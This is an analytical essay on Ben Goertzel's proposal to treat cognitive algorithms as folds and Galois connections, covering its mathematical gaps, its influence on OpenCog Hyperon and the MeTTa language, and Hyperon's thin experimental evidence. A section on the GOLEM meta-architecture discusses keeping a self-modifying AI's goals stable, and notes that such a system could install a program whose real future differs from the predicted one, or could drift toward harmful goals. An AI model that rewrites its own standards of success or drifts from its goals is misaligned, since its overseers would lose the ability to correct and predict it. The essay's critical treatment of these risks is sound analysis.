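The full title of *Patterns of Cognition* describes cognitive algorithms as Galois connections, but this is still a proposal to be worked out, because Goertzel does not write out a pair of adjoint functions for any of the six algorithms. He explains in general terms that one ordering covers the search space and the other the objective, and says what the splitting step would do in forward and backward chaining. The theorem holds without these pairs, because Mu and Oliveira's results apply to optimization problems in general. The coin problem, for instance, is not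 a Galois connection if we rank payments by number of coins. Every payment ranked at or below the best answer, two 3s, would have to make 6, but two 4s use the same number of coins and make 8. Mu and Oliveira acknowledge that not every problem fits the pattern.

### Which operations can be regrouped

Mutual associativity requires more than each operation being associative. Goertzel says that associativity holds for pattern mining because the system combines patterns with a form of "and" and a form of "or". Each is associative on its own, but if x is false and z is true, "(x and y) or z" is true while "x and (y or z)" is false. A pattern miner that uses only one of the two operations satisfies the condition, but one that mixes them generally does not.

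Evolutionary learning has a similar difficulty. A common kind of crossover joins the front of one string to the back of another, and the result can depend on which pair is joined first. Suppose AAA, BBB and CCC are joined in that order, with the cut after the second letter where the As meet the next string and after the first letter where the Cs are added. Joining BBB and CCC first gives BCC, and joining AAA to that gives AAC. Joining AAA and BBB first gives AAB, and joining that to CCC gives ACC. Goertzel suggests reversible program execution as a way to get associativity in program learning, but doesn't analyse crossover.

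Goertzel's theory also uses associativity to arrange knowledge in a hierarchy. He calls x a subpattern of y if x, combined with something else, forms a pattern in y. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, he wants this relation to be transitive, so that subpatterns of subpatterns count as subpatterns too. For this the operations must also be approximately *cost-associative*, meaning that regrouping three things changes the total cost of combining them by less than some constant.

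Suppose a phrase occurs in a verse and the verse in a song. The phrase takes 10 units, the rest of the verse 20, and joining them 2, for a total of 32. The verse on its own takes 35, so the phrase saves 3. The rest of the song takes 30, and joining it to the verse takes 3. With the verse's 35, the total is 68, against 70 for the song on its own, so the verse is a subpattern of the song. To show that the phrase is also a subpattern of the song, we join it to everything else in the song. If the two joins in this grouping take 8 units, the total is 10 + 20 + 30 + 8 = 68, which still saves 2. If they take 12, the total is 72 and nothing is saved. Goertzel shows that the subpattern relation is transitive to within the constant.

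Goertzel sees a link between the two uses of associativity. Where it holds, the hierarchy of subgoals in dynamic programming corresponds to a hierarchy of subpatterns, so recognizing patterns and choosing actions can support each other. He cautions that such a correspondence can hold formally without affecting how the system operates.

### One-way and two-way implications

For logical inference, Goertzel says that two-way implication is associative, unlike one-way implication, and he recommends formulating PLN's rules as two-way implications. He is right about the logical connectives. If A, B and C are all false, "(A implies B) implies C" is false but "A implies (B implies C)" is true. "If and only if" always gives the same value under both groupings.

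Ordinary chaining, by contrast, concludes A → C from A → B and B → C. With a third link, C → D, it reaches A → D whichever pair it joins first, because chaining is composition, which is already associative for one-way implications.

Two-way implications do matter for induction and abduction, which PLN also uses. Induction goes from A → B and A → C to B → C, and abduction from A → C and B → C to A → B. Neither is valid in ordinary logic. For example, dogs and cats are both animals, but dogs are not cats. Two-way links make both valid, because the system can reverse one link and then combine it with the other. But most knowledge is one-way, since every dog is an animal but few animals are dogs. A probabilistic system can instead use Bayes' rule to reverse a link when it knows how common each thing is.

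Goertzel connects two-way rules with reversible computing, in which a program keeps enough information to run backwards from its result to its inputs. Ordinary chaining loses information, since you can't tell from A → C alone that B was the middle term. A reversible version would have to keep the premises. Goertzel leaves the details of how this would work for PLN's rules to later work.

### When the links are uncertain

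Goertzel acknowledges that when probabilities are involved, even simple chaining can depend on how the steps are grouped. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose that A, B, C and D are each true half the time, and that the probability of B given A is 0.8, of C given B 0.9, and of D given C 0.7. Because the base rates are all 0.5, the probability of C is 0.1 when B is false, and the probability of D is 0.3 when C is false.

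If each statement depends only on the one before it, joining the first two links gives

P(C given A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and adding the third gives

P(D given A) = 0.74 × 0.7 + 0.26 × 0.3 = 0.596

Joining the last two links first gives 0.66 for D when B is true and 0.34 when B is false. The final answer is then 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.34, which is again 0.596.

Suppose the system measures the probability of C given A directly and finds 0.9, the highest value consistent with the other figures. A system that joins the first two links first can use this measurement, and gets 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. One that joins the last two links first never considers the relation between A and C, so it still gets 0.596. If D depends only on C, 0.66 is correct.

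Goertzel advises arranging inferences so that each link is independent of earlier ones given its immediate parents, as in a Bayesian network. The fold's grouping is then safe, even if other groupings are not. He says that for uncertain inference in general, the theorem becomes "merely an approximate heuristic guide".

### A metagraph that changes during the fold

The theorem is exact only if the metagraph stays the same while the fold and unfold run. In OpenCog, other processes keep adding conclusions to the Atomspace. If a new link appears in a region the fold has already processed, the result is correct for neither the old metagraph nor the new one. Goertzel calls this "a serious limitation" in the *General Theory*, though he thinks the changes are often too small to matter. He says nobody has worked out a version of the theorem for a changing metagraph.

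The 2020 paper describes such changes by treating the current metagraph as part of a huge fixed one that contains every possible edge up to some size. Creating an edge means bringing it in from the larger metagraph, and a counter records how many times an edge has gone out or come back. The mathematics then has a fixed object to work with, but a fold that is already running still cannot take account of an edge that arrives later.

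In *ActPC-Geom*, Goertzel (2025) returns to the dynamic programming theorem for a speculative neural network design that learns by reducing local prediction errors. He sketches an approximate version in which, if every step is within a small error ε of the exact one, the final answer has an error proportional to ε. He does not say how that error grows with the number of steps, which matters because a hundred errors of 0.01 could add up to 1.

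In an appendix, Goertzel reviews the theorem's conditions and finds them unproblematic in practice, but he never mentions associativity. He also says that shrinking is monotone in its input, meaning that adding candidates never removes an answer from the result. This is false by Mu and Oliveira's definition. Shrinking {3} to its largest member leaves 3, but shrinking {3, 5} leaves 5, so adding 5 removes 3. The condition that better parts make better wholes appears only briefly, as an algebraic requirement on the constructor, and he does not show that the network's measure of error satisfies it.

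## What Hyperon took from the theory

The theorem about folds and unfolds is only approximate in a system whose knowledge keeps changing, so its practical value depends on whether it helps anyone build such a system. Most of Hyperon's design is older than the theory, although the *General Theory* presents it as the end point of Goertzel's reasoning. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) dates the cognitive architecture, CogPrime, to 2012 and says that it still suits Hyperon. The paper also treats Hyperon as a general platform that could run other architectures. Hyperon's programming language, however, was still undecided in early 2021, and Goertzel says that a key motive for his work on folds, contradictory evidence and Galois connections was to inform its design.

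### From goals to actions

All of Hyperon's processes share the Atomspace. A top-level discrete decision system (DDS) chooses what the agent does next, using rules of the form

Context and Procedure → Goal

A context is a pattern in the system's observations, including its observations of itself. A procedure is a program in the Atomspace. Each rule links a context and a procedure to a goal, and its truth value reflects how reliably the procedure achieves the goal in that context.

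Suppose a household robot is low on power when someone asks it for a cup. One rule gives driving to the charger a 0.95 chance of keeping the robot charged, and another gives fetching the cup a 0.8 chance of helping the person. Each goal also has a short-term importance, say 0.3 for staying charged and 0.7 for helping. Goertzel proposes a probabilistic choice between procedures but does not specify a formula. If the probability of choosing a procedure is proportional to its chance of success times the importance of its goal, charging scores 0.285 and fetching scores 0.56, so the robot fetches the cup about two times in three. As the battery runs down, the charging goal gains importance and the robot becomes more likely to charge. If the robot keeps dropping cups, the system lowers the truth value of the fetching rule.

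Several COFO processes learn these rules. Evolutionary learning tries new procedures, pattern mining finds recurring contexts, and Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) infers untested rules from tested ones. Neural networks, attached as modules, handle low-level vision and movement. Atoms represent these networks, so a procedure can call them like any other program.

In 2021, Goertzel gave large language models a minor role, as "oracles" that could guide a more abstract process of language learning. In 2023, he and his colleagues expected these models to contribute to language, long-term memory, and quick and deliberate responses. They also warned against passing a plan to a neural network one action at a time. The network needs the whole plan because the best way to grip a cup depends on whether the robot will drink from it, wash it or hand it to someone.

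None of this requires folds, because the same rules would work with any inference and search methods that can read and write the Atomspace. The theory's influence is therefore more likely to appear in Hyperon's language.

### What the language was supposed to provide

In *Patterns of Cognition*, Goertzel draws up requirements for Atomese 2, the language that became MeTTa. Its types should be gradual, so that programmers can leave some of them open, and dependent, so that a type can include a value such as the length of a list. He also asks for:

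- efficient folds and unfolds over metagraphs, with memory, that a program can pause and resume
- probabilistic types, including probabilities of probabilities
- paraconsistent types, which keep the evidence for a statement separate from the evidence against it
- simple tools for sampling from probability distributions over metagraphs
- reversible inference rules and program steps
- a way to declare that a set of operations is mutually associative
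- a way to derive particular algorithms from Mu and Oliveira's theorems, so that the system could eventually derive its own

Pausing is useful because a fold over a large Atomspace can take a long time, and other work may turn out to be more promising. Goertzel suggests writing folds in continuation-passing style, in which each step receives the rest of the computation as an input. Suppose a fold has added up the weights of 4,000 edges out of 10,000. The program can store the subtotal and a function that will process the other 6,000, then call that function after doing other work. But a longer pause gives other processes more time to change edges that the fold has already counted.

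### MeTTa as metagraph rewriting

By December 2021, rewriting had become central to the design. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (Goertzel, 2021) describes a MeTTa program as a set of rules for rewriting a metagraph. The rules are also part of a metagraph, so programs can modify themselves or other programs.

The main operation is pattern matching. If the Atomspace contains `(gives Anna book Boris)`, the pattern `(gives Anna $x Boris)` matches it when the variable `$x` stands for `book`. A template such as `(owns Boris $x)` then produces `(owns Boris book)`.

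For calculation, MeTTa has equalities that work from left to right: `(= A B)` means roughly that the interpreter can evaluate A as B. Two of them are enough to count the items in a list:

```
(= (count Nil) 0)
(= (count (Cons $first $rest)) (+ 1 (count $rest)))
```

The first equality gives an empty list a count of 0. The second adds 1 for the first item and counts the rest. The interpreter looks for an equality whose left side matches the expression, substitutes the right side, and repeats this until nothing matches.

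These two rules define a fold, so programmers can already write folds in MeTTa. But the evaluation process that Goertzel and colleagues describe handles them like any other rules, with no special way to pause the count or reuse partial results. They say that efficient folding in the interpreter would do much to make their algorithms efficient, so it was still an aim in 2023.

Goertzel still included folds in the December 2021 paper, writing that chronomorphisms and other folds can express both pattern matching and the control of inference. He adds that folding over an entire large metagraph will often take too many resources, so the system should process the most promising edges first and sometimes stop partway. It could set the priorities from past experience or from the statistics of the metagraph. This is sensible engineering, but stopping early gives up the theorem's guarantee, because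 the fold can at best find the best answer among the edges it has processed.

The table compares the requirements with the two descriptions of MeTTa.

| Requirement | December 2021 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual and dependent types | Programmers can create type systems | Present |
| Pausable folds with memory | Proposal for organizing searches | Aim for the interpreter |
| Probabilistic types | Possible within the formal framework | Programmers can build them, but efficient checking is a challenge |
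| Paraconsistent types | General aim for Hyperon | No such feature in the description of MeTTa |
| Sampling over metagraphs | No sampling operation | Queries can return several results, but without odds |
| Reversible operations | No such feature | Two-way matching, which is weaker |
| Declared associativity | No such feature | No such feature |
| Deriving algorithms from the theorems | No such feature | No such feature |

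The gap in sampling matters because COFO chooses its next step by sampling. A MeTTa query for humans returns both Plato and Socrates if the Atomspace lists both as humans. A sampler would return one of them, with odds that the program can adjust. Programmers can add a sampler written in another language, such as Python, but code from outside MeTTa is harder for the system to inspect and rewrite.

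Two-way matching comes closer to what Goertzel wanted. MeTTa can fill in variables on both sides of a match, so a program can sometimes work out inputs from a result. This still falls short of reversible computing. If a program adds two whole numbers and gets 3, running it backwards gives four possible pairs (0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0). A reversible program would also have kept one of the original numbers, which would identify the right pair.

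A programmer could also write an equality that regroups a chain of operations, but the rule would work in only one direction. Neither description of MeTTa includes a way for the interpreter to use such a rule to find a grouping that takes less computation.

Goertzel and colleagues write that the theory "played a large role" in MeTTa's basic design, which is the best evidence of its influence. They do not trace particular features to it, and the emphasis on pattern matching has another obvious source, the pattern matcher that Linas Vepstas developed for the previous version of OpenCog. That matcher had grown into a programming system of its own. For Hyperon, the team simplified the matcher and moved the programming logic into a new language around it.

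Efficiency remained a problem in 2023. Adam Vandervorst, one of the paper's co-authors, points out that when one query feeds another, the interpreter runs the second query once for every result of the first, unless an extra compilation step prevents it. If the first query has 1,000 results, the interpreter runs 1,001 queries. A theory of folds might provide a way to merge the two steps into one pass, but Vandervorst doesn't mention folds and notes that many groups have already worked on the problem.

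### Later uses of the theory

Goertzel presented the Galois connection argument again in *Bridging AGI Theory and Practice with Galois Connections*, at the AGI-23 conference in 2023. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a different common formalism for Hyperon's components, "graph structured lambda theory", which describes programs as terms connected by rewrites. It presents this choice as a tentative conclusion from work on MeTTa and PLN, and calls rewrite rules the most natural form for programs in Hyperon. An undated article from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, describes MORK, a scalable version of the Atomspace with rapid access and no locking. Faster access would help any search of the Atomspace, including searches that are not folds.

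The theorem reappears in Goertzel's neural network design, *ActPC-Geom*. He says standard methods for graphics processors can handle most of the neural part, but he expects the Galois connection approach to matter more when the network works closely with a large set of symbolic rules. Many processors would then generate possible next steps in parallel, and an "aggregator" would keep those that reduce the network's prediction error. This follows Mu and Oliveira's division between listing candidates and choosing among them.

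In one of Goertzel's examples, the system has to name the home country of the sport that the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia played. One process proposes Italy, because Chinaglia was Italian, and another proposes the United Kingdom, because football comes from there. The aggregator compares both with a numerical encoding of the question and keeps the United Kingdom. The example is a hypothetical illustration of how the design might work. Goertzel says the next step is to implement small and medium-sized examples.

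### GOLEM and decentralized control

The ethics chapter of the *General Theory* deals with a system that can rewrite its own program. Goertzel wants such a system to keep its original goals while becoming far more intelligent, a property that he calls "steadfastness". His proposed design is GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, which could surround an AGI system such as OpenCog and control its changes:

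1. A Searcher looks for new programs that could run the system.
2. A Predictor estimates how likely each program is to lead to various possible futures.
3. A Goal Evaluator scores how well each future meets the system's goals.
4. A Metaprogram installs the program most likely to achieve the goals.

A Tester measures how well the Predictor would have predicted past events. In the fixed version of GOLEM, the Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator and the structure of the historical records never change, so the system cannot rewrite its own standard of success. In the adaptive version, everything can change. Goertzel thinks that the fixed version would be easier to prove safe but that the adaptive one would learn better.

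Goertzel only sketches a formal argument that GOLEM may be steadfast. Its dependence on the Predictor is a serious difficulty. Tests on past data can measure how accurate the Predictor was about earlier programs, but a much more capable program may do things that no earlier one could. The Goal Evaluator could then score every predicted future correctly while the system installs a program that leads to a different future from the one predicted.

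In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues described a self-modifying version that tests each change and can undo it, and they found it more interesting to let the goals change slowly with experience. Some theorists expect such systems to drift towards harmful goals. Goertzel sees no rational reason to believe this and suspects that any drift would be towards compassion, but he concedes that his view rests more on intuition than on rigorous results.

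Goertzel also argues that good ethics in AGI will depend on who controls the first systems. If companies or armies build them to pursue narrow goals without question, he thinks the systems won't be free to reflect on their values and improve them. He thinks open-source code isn't enough, because much of a system's behaviour comes from data and experience that its owner can keep private. He therefore favours networks that many parties own and run, which is the premise of SingularityNET.

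The Atomspace therefore has to extend across networks with different owners, and pattern matching has to search all of its parts automatically. Goertzel also wants a shared language in which AI processes can describe themselves to one another and arrange to cooperate. Folds are harder to run on a distributed metagraph, because its parts may be on distant machines and their owners can change them at any time. GOLEM's Metaprogram is a central authority by design, and the chapter leaves open who would control it.

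### The experimental evidence

Goertzel and colleagues offer thin evidence for Hyperon. The most relevant result concerns PLN, whose lead developer, Nil Geisweiller, reports that a few lines of MeTTa were enough to write a program that can reason forwards from axioms, backwards from a conclusion, or outwards from a statement in between. With it, the team could run some PLN rules backwards, which the old OpenCog could never do. This supports the claim that MeTTa is expressive. But the program searches by brute force, and the hardest part, steering it towards promising steps, depended on a part of MeTTa that was still unfinished.

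Goertzel and colleagues also mention prototypes for playing Pong and controlling simple agents in Minecraft. They describe Jonathan Warrell's short MeTTa implementation of a theory of sets that can contain themselves. Matthew Iklé reports "dramatic" gains in speed and accuracy from an early experiment on attention allocation. Goertzel and colleagues give no benchmark scores for any of this work. In October 2023 they called Hyperon "pre-alpha", said it lacked many abilities of a one-year-old child, and planned an alpha release for around the end of March 2024.

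All of these reports come from people involved in the project, who acknowledge that a small group had developed Hyperon in a somewhat insular way. None of the reports tests the theory's main practical claim, that folds can make these algorithms efficient. The team could test this by running the same PLN problems as an ordinary search and as a prioritized fold, then comparing the time taken and the quality of the answers.

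### Theory first or scale first

At the start of the *General Theory*, Goertzel contrasts two ways of working towards AGI. Researchers such as Hutter begin with a general theory and derive systems from it. The more common approach is to build increasingly powerful neural networks, see what they can do, and explain the results afterwards. Goertzel places his own work closer to Hutter's approach.

Goertzel points out that neural networks had fairly useful theory for decades but produced only small, unimpressive results until the supporting technology matured. He and his colleagues hope that other AI methods, including their own, will improve similarly once they can run at the scale of large language models. That could be true, and it would explain the lack of results so far. It also means that failure at small scale would be weak evidence against the theory.

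In 2023, they thought that language models generalized only slightly beyond their training data, and that this set them apart from powerful AGI. A later result on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark counts against treating this as a lasting limit. The benchmark places an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the agent has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. On September 10, 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* reported ARC Prize's independent evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.
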